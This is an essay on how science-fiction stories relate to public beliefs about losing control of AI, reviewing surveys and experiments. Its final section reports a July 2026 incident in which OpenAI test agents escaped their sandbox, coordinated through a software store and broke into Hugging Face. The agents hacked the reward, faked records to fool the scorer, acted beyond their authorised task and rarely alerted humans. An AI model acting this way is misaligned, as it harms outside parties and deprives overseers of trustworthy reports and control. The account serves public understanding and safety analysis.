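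About 13% of the sample expressed what Brewer and colleagues call a Pandora's box frame, in which a technology has catastrophic effects or gets out of control. This group included 56 people who mentioned the end of the world or a takeover, but also people worried about surveillance or jobs. Only about 1% of respondents both expressed this frame and mentioned a fictional portrayal. People who thought of films may still have been worried, since an answer like "Skynet" already implies danger. But naming a fictional AI had no significant relationship with support for real AI, while expressing a Pandora's box frame was associated with lower support.

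People who watched more science fiction were somewhat more likely to name it. Each step up the viewing scale, for example from a few times a month to a few times a week, multiplied the odds by about 1.3. (The article prints an odds ratio of 10.02, which can't be right for the coefficient of 0.28 beside it.) People who watched more science fiction were not significantly more or less likely to describe AI as a Pandora's box. People who followed technology news were more likely to describe it that way, but they were also more likely to describe it as a source of progress.

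Six months later Brewer and colleagues interviewed 1,205 of the same people again to see whose support for AI had changed. They measured support on a scale from 0 to 4, by averaging answers about developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. Science fiction viewing did not by itself predict any change. It did so only in combination with other habits, and these combinations pulled in opposite directions:

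- **News.** Among people who regularly followed technology news, the model predicted support of 2.89 for science fiction fans and 2.30 for people who rarely watched it. Among people who rarely followed such news, the figures were almost the same, at 2.40 and 2.33.
- **Conversation.** Among science fiction fans, predicted support was 2.65 for those who rarely talked about new technology and only 1.77 for those who often did. For people who rarely watched science fiction, talking made little difference.

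Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news helped viewers interpret what they had watched. Of the 2020 stories they sampled, 55% presented AI as progress and 33% as a Pandora's box, which may have made fiction's friendly machines seem more relevant and its murderous ones less plausible. Conversation may have had the opposite effect because menacing machines are more fun to talk about. Both explanations are guesses, since the survey did not record which films people watched or what they said to their friends. The effects were also small. Together with a similar effect for news and conversation, they explained less than one additional percentage point of the variation in support. The gaps above are large because they compare people at opposite ends of the scales.

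If the explanation about news is right, though, fiction's influence depends on what else people hear about AI. A fan who followed the news in 2020 mostly read about useful applications. By autumn 2026, the same fan would have read about agents breaking into another company's computers, and might have drawn a different lesson from the same films.

The survey also measured support for AI rather than belief that people will lose control of it, and one does not always predict the other. Somebody might favour public funding for AI research because they worry about control, or want to ban AI because it threatens their job. The survey took place more than two years before ChatGPT's release, when supporting or opposing AI was a fairly abstract matter for most people.

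### What a correlation would show

Even if a survey found that science fiction fans were more afraid of losing control of AI, this would not show that the films had frightened them. People who are already uneasy about technology may choose films that match their mood, and something else, such as age or an interest in computers, may affect both what people watch and what they fear. Someone whose worry came from the news might also mention *The Terminator* only because it is the quickest way to explain the worry. Brewer and colleagues interviewed the same people twice, so the viewing they measured came before the change in support, but a trait that nobody measured could still explain both.

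Films about AI have reached nearly everyone, so they may have influenced fans and other people alike. The lack of a difference between the two groups therefore doesn't show that films have no influence. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 CBS News poll in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several films about AI, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Some of that 19% would have known the plots anyway, like the student in Budapest. Experiments can partly get around this problem by randomly assigning which story each person sees.

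News and fiction are also hard to separate because news reports can refer to fiction. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), an Associated Press report on a poll, describes the risk that AI could evade human control as "once the stuff of science fiction". Someone who has never watched a robot film can pick up the comparison from such an article, and a survey would probably record their source as the news.

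### Beyond Britain and America

Before chatbots became common, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, researchers in Britain, asked people how they felt about eight common narratives about AI, four optimistic and four pessimistic. Kelley and colleagues report that a strong majority of the narratives in this survey, published in 2019, aroused more concern than excitement. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) report in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* that benefits outweighed risks in only two, including the idea that AI could make life easier. If so, at least two of the optimistic narratives worried people more than they excited them, and respondents were evidently not just adopting the attitude of each story they heard. But the survey measured reactions to the narratives, so it can't show where people had first encountered them.

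Kelley and colleagues surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019. Forty percent got information about AI from films or television shows, compared with 45% from social media and 42% from television reports. Only 13% mentioned their own use of products containing AI. Some respondents treated fiction as evidence. An American asked whether people no longer watched films or read science fiction, since "It ALWAYS ends badly", and an Australian who was impressed by AI's potential also thought it could wipe out humanity, "a la Terminator".

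Worry about AI varies much more between countries than access to Hollywood films does. When Kelley and colleagues asked what feelings AI brought to mind, between 30% and 33% of people in Australia, Canada, the United States and France expressed worry, compared with 21% in Brazil, 14% in South Korea, 11% in Nigeria and 9% in India. South Koreans were the most likely to give a "futuristic" answer, at 38%, yet few of them expressed worry. The "futuristic" category is loose, since it covers film titles and Skynet but also plain words like "advanced" and "automation". Still, the South Korean answers show that people can associate AI with the future without associating it with disaster. South Korean respondents often mentioned smart homes and AI assistants, and Kelley and colleagues think this everyday familiarity may help explain the difference.

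These comparisons are limited because the survey did not measure how many AI films people in each country had seen, and its online panels in Brazil, India and Nigeria overrepresented city dwellers. Respondents on Indian panels also have a reputation for giving answers they think will please, which may account for some of the optimism there. Even so, Hollywood films can hardly be the main reason worry was three times as common in Canada as in Nigeria, so local circumstances must affect how people interpret them.

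In Hungary, for example, the films are mostly imported. The students Vicsek and Pinter interviewed described futures they might live through in Budapest, but they took their images of disaster from American films. None of the interviews included a reference to Hungarian science fiction.

### Ten years instead of two hundred

Brauner and colleagues asked about expectations more directly in a German survey. They gave 1,100 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts short statements about what AI would be like in ten years, and asked how likely each was. They converted the answers to a scale from -100 (will not happen) to +100 (will happen). The scores are averages, so +18 does not mean that 18% of people agreed.

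| In ten years, AI... | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| supervises our private life | +55.6 | +61.1 |
| destroys many jobs | +45.7 | +56.5 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | +18.1 | -24.2 |
| is more intelligent than humans | +17.6 | -5.9 |
| has its own consciousness | -10.7 | -51.7 |
| considers humans as a threat | -11.6 | -46.7 |
| destroys humanity | -19.8 | -76.0 |

The public leaned towards expecting a loss of control within ten years, while the experts leaned against it. But on average, the public thought it unlikely that AI would become conscious, regard people as a threat or destroy humanity. Their expectation was closer to researchers' definition of loss of control, which requires neither consciousness nor malice, than to the plot of *The Terminator*. They also considered surveillance and job losses much more likely than any of these outcomes.

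This result is a reason to be cautious about the idea that the public simply believes what it sees in films. Brauner and colleagues say that simplified narratives and popular media often shape public opinion, citing Cave, Coughlan and Dihal among others, but they did not ask respondents what they watched. The gap between the public and the experts could equally come from distrust of companies, or from a looser idea of what "controlled" means. For example, someone who feels unable to keep their data private may think that AI is already out of control in some sense. The experts are also an imperfect standard. The researchers found these academics through their own contacts and public email lists, and because each person rated only 15 of the 71 statements, about 25 experts would have judged each statement.

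The ten-year horizon also complicates the finding about temporal distancing. The students in Budapest expected robot uprisings to be a century or more away, while Germans with a median age of 51 thought a loss of control within a decade was more likely than not. The groups differed in age and nationality, but they were also considering different events. People may think a war with machines is far off and still expect to lose control of AI fairly soon. If so, temporal distancing applies mainly to the kind of danger shown in films.

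### Polls after July 2026

American pollsters asked about AI repeatedly in the autumn of 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face and public warnings from people in the industry. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In another poll, covered in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk of that outcome. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Ortutay and Sanders describe a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control.

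These figures are high, but they mostly measure worry and priorities rather than expectations. People can want protection against something they don't expect to happen. The polls do suggest that many Americans don't see the danger as generations away. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% thought that companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until somebody can evaluate their safety. People who expected no trouble for 200 years probably wouldn't ask for this, although some respondents may have been thinking of more immediate dangers, such as fraud or unemployment.

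None of these polls can show that the July incident caused the September figures, because none of the pollsters asked the public the same question about loss of control shortly before and shortly after the incident. Quinnipiac came closest, asking in both March and September 2026 whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September 53% expected more harm, which the pollsters describe as little changed. The incident and the warnings that followed it did not noticeably change that opinion, but opinion about daily life is a poor proxy for worry about loss of control. A person could have become much more worried about rogue agents over the summer and still have found AI useful at work.

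Over the longer period from 2023 to 2026, the share of American liberals concerned that AI might cause the end of humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Those three years included the spread of chatbots, a change of president and the events of July, so the comparison can't isolate any one cause. But films are an unlikely explanation for the rise, because liberals and conservatives grew up with the same ones, such as *Terminator*.

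Politics is a more likely explanation. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a September poll for The Economist in which 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. In 2020, Brewer and colleagues found that Republicans were less supportive of AI than Democrats, and that their support fell further over the following six months. Support for AI is not the same as concern about its risks, but the partisan pattern seems to have reversed within six years, and party leaders and current events probably explain that better than stories that have hardly changed. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* suggests that concern has grown in Britain as well, and links its poll to a week of warnings about the technology.

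Pollsters also asked people what they feared most, and the answers don't closely match the films. When Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose between two dangers, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. In August, TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* reported that the main fear was still that AI would replace workers. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could "just see" self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate around the clock, loading and unloading. His image was as vivid as any the students in Budapest took from *The Matrix*, but it came from the road he drives for work.

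## Does watching or reading such a story change what people think?

One film or text can shift some attitudes to AI, at least for an hour or so, but most of the measured shifts are small. Nobody appears to have shown that an escape story makes people think a loss of control is more likely. Randomized experiments are better evidence of such effects than surveys, but most have used pictures, labels or short texts, and very few have used a whole film about AI.

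### Four ways a story could work

Psychologists have proposed several routes from a story to a belief, and each makes a different prediction.

Narrative transportation is absorption in a story, so that people picture the scenes, feel for the characters and stop questioning the plot. If escape stories persuade by absorbing people, the most absorbed viewers should change their minds the most, and a gripping story should change minds more than a dry report of the same events. Science fiction may be less persuasive than other stories, possibly because readers keep its world separate from their own. *Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, describes experiments by Rapp and others in which people used information from stories to answer questions about the real world, but did so less when the story had a fantastical setting.

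The communication researcher George Gerbner argued that people who watch a lot of television gradually come to see the world as television portrays it, an effect called cultivation. Brewer and colleagues note a later version, in which watching a particular genre matters more than total viewing. In either version, a single film has little effect, but after years of science fiction, heavy viewers should hold different views from light viewers. The survey by Brewer and colleagues is evidence against the simplest form of this idea, since science fiction fans were on average no more hostile to AI than other people.

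Availability is the tendency to judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind, which is why people worry more about flying just after a plane crash. A story can have this effect even if it is familiar and people aren't absorbed in it. Reminding people of *The Terminator* before asking them about AI should make the danger seem greater, and the effect should fade as they stop thinking about the film.

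Imagining an event may also make it seem more likely. The psychologist John Carroll reported in 1978 that people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 US presidential election thought a Carter victory more likely than people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning did. Carroll attributed this to availability, because an event that someone has just pictured is easy to picture again. If he is right, people's estimates should rise only for the particular event they imagined, whatever they feel about AI in general. The students in Budapest do not fit this explanation well, because many could describe a war with machines but still placed it a century or more away.

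### Reminders of *The Terminator*

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested the effect of menacing pictures. Their experiment was part of the March 2020 survey that Brewer and colleagues later analysed. Everyone read a short definition of AI. Some people also read a sentence about its benefits, some read that it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity", some read both sentences and some read neither. Separately, the researchers assigned each person to one of four picture conditions:

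- the Skynet logo, a Terminator robot and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film
- two real personal robots
- Amazon's Echo Dot speaker and the logo of Apple's Siri
- no picture

The pictures alone made no significant difference to support for AI, but the sentences made a small one. On a scale from 0 to 4, average support was 2.59 among people who read the hopeful sentence and 2.41 among those who read the alarming one, a gap of 0.17 standard deviations. A randomly chosen reader of the hopeful sentence would be more supportive than a randomly chosen reader of the alarming one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the sentences had no effect. Neither group differed significantly from people who read no extra sentence.

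Pictures did matter in combination with text. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw the Echo and Siri with the hopeful sentence, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw Skynet and Ultron with the alarming one. This half-point gap may exaggerate the effect of the pictures, because it compares the two most extreme of 16 groups, each with about 120 people, and those two groups also read different sentences. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that a matching sentence helped people decide what the picture implied about real AI.

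Campaigners who want to ban autonomous weapons often call them "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of exploiting science fiction to scare people. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested the phrase's effect in an experiment with a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, which they describe in an article for Good Authority. They varied whether the questions used the phrase. They also reminded half the sample of science fiction by asking which films and series they had seen, then asked about the weapons. The other half got these questions in the reverse order. Neither the phrase nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Opposition to the weapons was already high, which left less room for either to increase it, and few people mentioned science fiction when they explained their fears in their own words.

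Devoted science fiction viewers, however, were more opposed to autonomous weapons than other people were, and more opposed still if they had answered the film questions first. A reminder may only work on people who have many films to remember, which would combine cultivation and availability. But Young and Carpenter could not control how many films people had watched over their lives, so the experiment tested only the extra effect of the reminder. That effect may be a fluke, since it appeared in one subgroup and not in the whole sample. The viewers' stronger opposition to autonomous weapons also differs from the finding that fans were no more hostile to AI in general, perhaps because an armed robot is much closer to *The Terminator* than a voice assistant is.

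### A film about a friendly robot

Appel and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students, 41 of them women, to watch one of two complete films released in 2012. In *Robot and Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends the robot that looks after him. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which doesn't involve robots, journalists interview the inventor of a time machine. The students answered questions straight after the film and again about two weeks later.

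Students who had watched the robot film were not significantly more willing to use such a robot than the other group, although Appel and colleagues conclude that science fiction leads to greater acceptance of a technology. On a five-point scale, their willingness was 0.16 points higher than the other group's just after the film and 0.12 points higher two weeks later. With so few students, the immediate result is compatible with anything from a fall of about a third of a point to a rise of about two thirds.

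The film did give students a clearer idea of what a care robot might do. They rated their own understanding one point higher than the other group did on a five-point scale, and 0.97 points higher two weeks later. Students with a clearer idea tended to feel that such robots fitted their principles, and those who felt this tended to be more willing to use one. Appel and colleagues combine these links into an indirect effect of the film on willingness, which was statistically significant both times. However, only the film was randomly assigned. The later links are correlations, and students who already liked the idea of robots may have scored higher on all of these questions. The researchers also note that understanding a technology better may put some people off it, which could explain why there was no overall change.

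Absorption doesn't explain the results. Students found the two films almost equally absorbing, and those who were more absorbed in the robot film did not respond to it differently. The film mainly gave them a mental picture of the technology. Escape stories may likewise give people a detailed idea of a rogue machine without persuading them to expect one. But the robot film was a gentle comedy about old age, so results from it can't show what a frightening film would do. Appel and colleagues say stories that present technology as the dangerous result of human hubris might have more negative effects.

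### Eight pages of warnings

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, a more recent experiment, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether people's views of AI can change in a single sitting. They mainly wanted to know whether it matters if writers describe AI in human terms, such as by saying that a model "thinks". Between January and May 2026 they recruited Americans with no background in computer science and analysed the answers of 815 who passed a reading test. Most read neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems, with or without the human terms. The wording made no clear difference to their opinions, including their views on losing control of AI.

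Another 97 people read a packet of nonfiction that the researchers called "Doomsday". It contained excerpts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a New York Times article about the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and a report by Anthropic on a simulation in which its model Claude resorted to blackmail.

These readers rated AI's effect on society 0.40 lower on a five-point scale than they had before reading. The other groups' ratings rose by 0.05 to 0.13. Everyone answered the same question before and after, so this is good evidence that one session of alarming reading can lower people's opinion of AI. Their confidence in safety testing also fell, by 0.32. The researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, but this can't explain the fall, because the other groups' scores rose on the same questions.

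Hou and colleagues also measured belief in loss of control. Average agreement in the Doomsday group fell from 3.21 to 3.07, but the statistical test did not clearly favour either a change or no change. A difference in the questions would explain a drop better than the idea that eight pages of warnings reassured people. Before reading, participants rated fairly mild statements, such as that humans may become too reliant on AI for important decisions. Afterwards they rated stronger ones, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced systems. Someone could easily accept the first statement and doubt the second.

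Agreement fell in all five groups, but it fell least among the Doomsday readers, by 0.14, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 in the others. The warnings may therefore have made people more willing to accept the stronger statements. Hou and colleagues did not test this comparison, however, and the largest falls were among people who had just read about shopping and film recommendations, which might have made them less worried about an off switch. The pattern is a reason to repeat the experiment with identical questions, but it doesn't show that the warnings strengthened belief in loss of control.

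### What a disaster film did for climate change

Researchers have learned more about how viewers are affected by films about climate change than by films about AI. In *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), global warming shuts down an Atlantic current and brings on an ice age almost at once. Like stories about escaping AI, the film takes a danger that scientists discuss and speeds it up to fit a two-hour plot.

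*The Day After Tomorrow*, an essay by Leiserowitz named after the film, describes three national surveys in the United States, one just before the film's release and two in the months after. Among people who had seen the film, 83% were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of those who had not. Viewers were also more likely to think that warming could cause a new ice age. Leiserowitz concludes that a film can have social impact "at scale". The surveys accounted for differences in politics and demographics, but viewers had chosen to see the film, so some may already have been more concerned. About a tenth of Americans saw it, so even if it caused the entire 11-point difference, it would have raised national concern by only about one point.

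Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Does tomorrow ever come?*, surveyed 301 filmgoers at a cinema in Norwich, England, before and after they saw the film. Their average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale. About 26% became more concerned and 12% less, while 61% did not change. But their average rating of how likely they were to experience climate change in their lifetimes fell from 5.55 to 5.32 on an eight-point scale. German audiences also judged climate change less probable after the film.

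The researchers think viewers came to regard extreme events as science fiction, and therefore as less likely. One viewer complained that "you didn't know exactly where the truth ended and Hollywood started". The changes were small, and without a comparison group the researchers can't rule out that people would have answered differently the second time anyway. The results don't necessarily contradict the American ones, because the questions differed. A film could teach people that warming might cause an ice age and still make them doubt they would live to see such an event.

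If this is right, a story can raise concern about a danger while making it seem less likely. A researcher who measured only worry would miss the second effect. This also suggests a limit to Carroll's finding. Everybody knew that Carter might win the election, so people had no reason to dismiss the win they imagined, but an implausible film may give viewers such a reason. Nobody has tested whether a film about AI has the same two effects.

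A month later, Lowe and colleagues spoke with 11 of the filmgoers. Several still found the film thought-provoking and at least one had started recycling more, but another said that "the feelings fade" as daily life takes over. One compared it to the horror film *28 Days Later*, which had left them thinking for a month about how to survive among zombies. Eleven volunteers are too few to establish how long such effects last. But the students who watched *Robot and Frank* kept their clearer idea of a care robot for two weeks, so people's idea of a technology may last longer than the feelings that came with it.

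### Stories about one's own life

Most escape stories are about other people, often in space or after a war. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a risk feels closer when people imagine it disrupting their own lives. They built a writing program that sets up a scenario from details of someone's circumstances, then suggests short continuations as the person writes. One experiment divided 1,007 Americans into three groups. The first used the program to write for about six minutes about waiting 14 months for a specialist's appointment because of cuts to science funding. The second read a professionally written story on the same issue, and the third used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. A second experiment, with 894 people, used the same design with a scenario about a cyberattack on satellites.

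Writing about their own lives made both risks feel closer to participants than reading the prepared story did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. Compared with unrelated writing, the differences were 0.80 and 0.90. These effects are much larger than the one Bingaman and colleagues found with a sentence about the end of humanity, although the two experiments measured different things.

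Opinions about policy were less predictable. On satellite security, the writers' support for action was 0.54 standard deviations higher than that of people who read the story. On science funding the difference was 0.16, and compared with unrelated writing it was not statistically significant. People who knew little about science funding were more affected, while those who knew more hardly changed their opinions. The researchers had expected a stronger effect on satellites, the less polarising subject. But they also asked more detailed policy questions in the second experiment, so the subject may not be the only reason for the difference.

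The results are relevant to temporal distancing because they show that a few minutes of imagining can make an unfamiliar risk feel closer. Absorption again seems to have mattered less than expected. The program appeared to affect opinions mainly by making the issue feel relevant to people's own lives, but the researchers did not assign that feeling at random, so they can't be sure it was the cause. A story about an office that can no longer overrule its scheduling software might therefore do more to make a loss of control feel close than another story about a war with Skynet. But AI takeover is a familiar idea, and familiarity was associated with weaker effects in the science funding experiment. Making a risk feel closer also doesn't necessarily make it seem more probable.

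### The missing experiment

A search of research from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment in which people watched or read an AI takeover story and then judged how likely a loss of control was, though one may exist. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a review of English-language research published up to 2025, describes the genre's influence as complex and heavily dependent on context. That finding is consistent with the experiments above, but it doesn't predict how a particular film will affect a particular audience.

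In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts whether "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and 35% agreed. Field then gave each expert one of four texts, including a vivid scenario set in the near future, and asked again. This is close to the design needed to test whether a story changes people's minds, but with fewer than 30 people per text on average, it could reliably detect only a large effect. The experts were also far from typical viewers of *The Terminator*, and the scenario came from an essay of forecasts rather than a novel or film.

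An experiment on stories about escaping AI would need to compare them with both an unrelated story and a factual account of the same risk. Without the factual account, researchers couldn't tell whether the plot or the information in it changed people's minds. They would also have to ask the same questions before the story, just after it and some weeks later, including when people expect humans to lose control of AI. Even then, participants would already know several such stories, so a weak result could mean either that the stories have little influence or that they had most of it years ago.

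## How closely did the July 2026 OpenAI incident resemble the stories?

The incident closely resembled an escape story in outline. AI agents got out of a closed test environment and broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI, which was running them, did not realise for another week. It differed from the stories in most other ways. The agents were trying to pass a test, some gave up their own chance of passing to help the rest, and people could stop them once they knew what was happening.

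### The test and the break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It used a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent is given software with a known flaw and must turn the flaw into a working attack. The agent proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI turned off the safeguards that normally block such work and ran the agents in a sandbox without direct internet access. The agents could install software only through an internal store, and they found a way out through it.

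Some of the tasks were probably impossible, though nobody intended this. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and Greenblatt works for the research group Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning.

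On 8 July, agents in the test reached the public internet. That evening one of them left a request for help in the software store, where other agents could see it. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but within a few hours more than 50 were using the store as a message board. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of those agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

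The attack began with Hugging Face logins that an agent found exposed online on 10 July. By the next afternoon agents were running their own commands inside the company's systems. They got from one machine to administrator-level access in several parts of the network in less than 13 hours. According to Hugging Face's write-up, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*, the agents were inside for roughly two and a half days. Many of them, including the main organisers, stopped running early on 12 July for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

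Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company had worked out that the attacker was an autonomous AI system but did not know which model was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, after an alert, OpenAI's staff discovered agents tampering with its research computers. While investigating, they found stolen Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them and learned that it had already done so (Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026). OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed its role on 21 July.

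The agents took credentials and four private collections of code. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 separate actions in a later timeline, which the security expert Schneier (2026) reproduces in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets apparently linked to ExploitGym or a similar test. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered the public models or datasets on its site.

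### What changed after the first reports

In July OpenAI described its models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and said they had broken in to get the test answers. Hugging Face came to the same conclusion. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the correct flags within hours of starting the message board. But the agents believed that an automated scorer would also read the record of their work and fail them if they had not used the intended flaw. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI was running no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they had and received full marks.

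The evidence that the agents were mainly interested in the scorer is fairly good, but the exact figures are less reliable. Of 100 agents that joined the attack during its peak hour for recruitment, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. However, an AI system classified the motives, and the investigators had no time to check its work carefully. The two motives also overlap, because a record of another agent's attempt might contain both an answer and a clue about the scoring. OpenAI's technical report, published the same day as METR's, still describes the aim as stealing solutions.

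The reported starting date also changed. At a security conference on 5 August, OpenAI revealed that agents had been using improvised message boards since May. Its technical report goes back further, to a file that agents left in the software store on 20 April. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note there asking others to upload it. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet, and around then a team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity.

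On 27 June security staff traced suspicious traffic to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the store as a message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later the agents' traffic knocked the store offline. Responders found that somebody or something had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents escaped again the next day. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

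The first reports described a sudden breakout, as in a film. Later reports describe more than two months of smaller violations. Different people at OpenAI each saw some of them, but nobody connected them. This pattern is common in industrial accidents but rare in fiction about AI.

### Feature by feature

One reader of Hugging Face's disclosure commented that the attack was "literally the plot of terminator 2", and another corrected this to *Terminator 3*. The table compares the incident with the stock plot and with Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*.

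| Feature | Stock plot | Hogan's novel | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Freedom, power or an order taken too literally | Survival, which its makers programmed in | Passing a test, mainly by learning how to fool the scorer |
| Self-awareness | Often the turning point | Grows during the experiment | Agents kept track of their tasks, budgets and records; whether they were conscious is unknown |
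| Hostility | Usual | None at first; it defends itself against interference | No sign of any |
| One mind or many | Usually one | One | About 1,200 agents in contact and 700 attacking, nearly all running the same model |
| Secrecy | It hides its plans from people | Not important to the plot | Agents hid cheating from automated checks and rarely thought about hiding it from people |
| Speed | Seconds to days | Builds up test by test | A few days, after weeks of smaller violations |
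| How people noticed | Too late, when it disobeys or kills | They were watching throughout | Hugging Face's monitoring caught it; OpenAI made the connection a week later |
| Harm | Deaths, sometimes of nearly everyone | Deaths on the station | Stolen credentials, code and data; no reported injuries |
| Could people still stop it? | No, or only at a terrible cost | They could not switch it off | Yes, once they knew about it |

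The motive is closer to the misunderstanding version of the plot than to Skynet or a machine that fights to stay alive. OpenAI calls the behaviour "reward hacking", which means finding an unintended way to earn a reward without doing the task properly. In one earlier training exercise, an agent had to recreate a program that it was not supposed to see. It found a way to copy the original, and the training process rewarded it. OpenAI found that such cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the model behind most of the attack. This explanation is plausible and does not require a moment of awakening, but it relies on OpenAI's account because METR's agreement with the company did not cover how the behaviour arose.

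The agents were also surprisingly willing to end their own runs. To learn about the scorer, they needed volunteers for experiments that would probably make the volunteer fail its task or crash. Some agents tried to recruit others that had little of their computing budget left. One told a volunteer to go ahead only if it would accept "permadeath", and the volunteer did. Another agent had a very large budget left and hesitated, then concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

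The agents weren't necessarily indifferent to continuing. One that still had a good chance of passing deleted its own experiment minutes before submitting its work, because the experiment might have spoiled the result. Continuing to run seems to have been useful to these agents mainly for finishing the task. That could give an agent a reason to protect itself, but the July records suggest it can also lead an agent to give up its run when it thinks its own chances are gone.

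Some of the messages read like a robot waking up. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board," one agent wrote in its reasoning, adding that it had found other agents. Models learn to write from human text, so an exclamation like this is poor evidence of a feeling. The evidence that agents understood their situation is much stronger. Many noted that Hugging Face was outside their task, and one stated that the user had authorised an attack only on the target server. A few held back. One decided that the attack was malicious and did not take part. Another, consulted about emailing a researcher to request data, vetoed the idea as manipulative. The agents had planned to send the email from a computer they had hacked.

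Scruples about the attack seldom made much difference. One agent acknowledged that the attack went beyond the intended task and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents already active on the message board before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. Machines in films rarely justify their actions by pointing to what their peers are doing.

The agents' organisation was the part of the incident least like the stories. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran the same unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. The agents took names, divided up work, set up mailboxes and gave one another the right to veto risky steps. One organiser sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. But agents also overwrote one another's work, one accidentally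 impersonated another, and one allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan before going ahead, so the system was far from a single mind. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for the test; they had not multiplied by themselves, as the program in *The Adolescence of P-1* does.

The agents seldom reasoned about hiding from people, but the evidence on secrecy is only partly reassuring. At least a fifth of the agents in METR's dataset showed interest in falsifying the records of their work, and about 7% managed to fake some entries in small trials. Their stated aim was to deceive the automated scorer. Agents also gave malicious files at Hugging Face harmless-looking descriptions. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them tried. One reasoned that it was not its task to report exposed credentials.

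These findings depend heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reading because the records were too long for three people. The model had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The finding that agents rarely plotted against people is less secure than the finding that 700 of them joined the attack, because judgements about intentions are harder to check than counts of messages and participants.

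The ending was an anticlimax. When Hugging Face cancelled the credentials, some of the remaining agents treated this as a technical fault, and one guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait until it recovered. OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July and had stopped all work with the research model by 25 July, although on 29 July it found one more version from the same family still running. People could stop the agents whenever they decided to, but they had difficulty noticing that they needed to, especially at OpenAI. Hugging Face may have lost time too. The break-in took place over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes "any day of the week".

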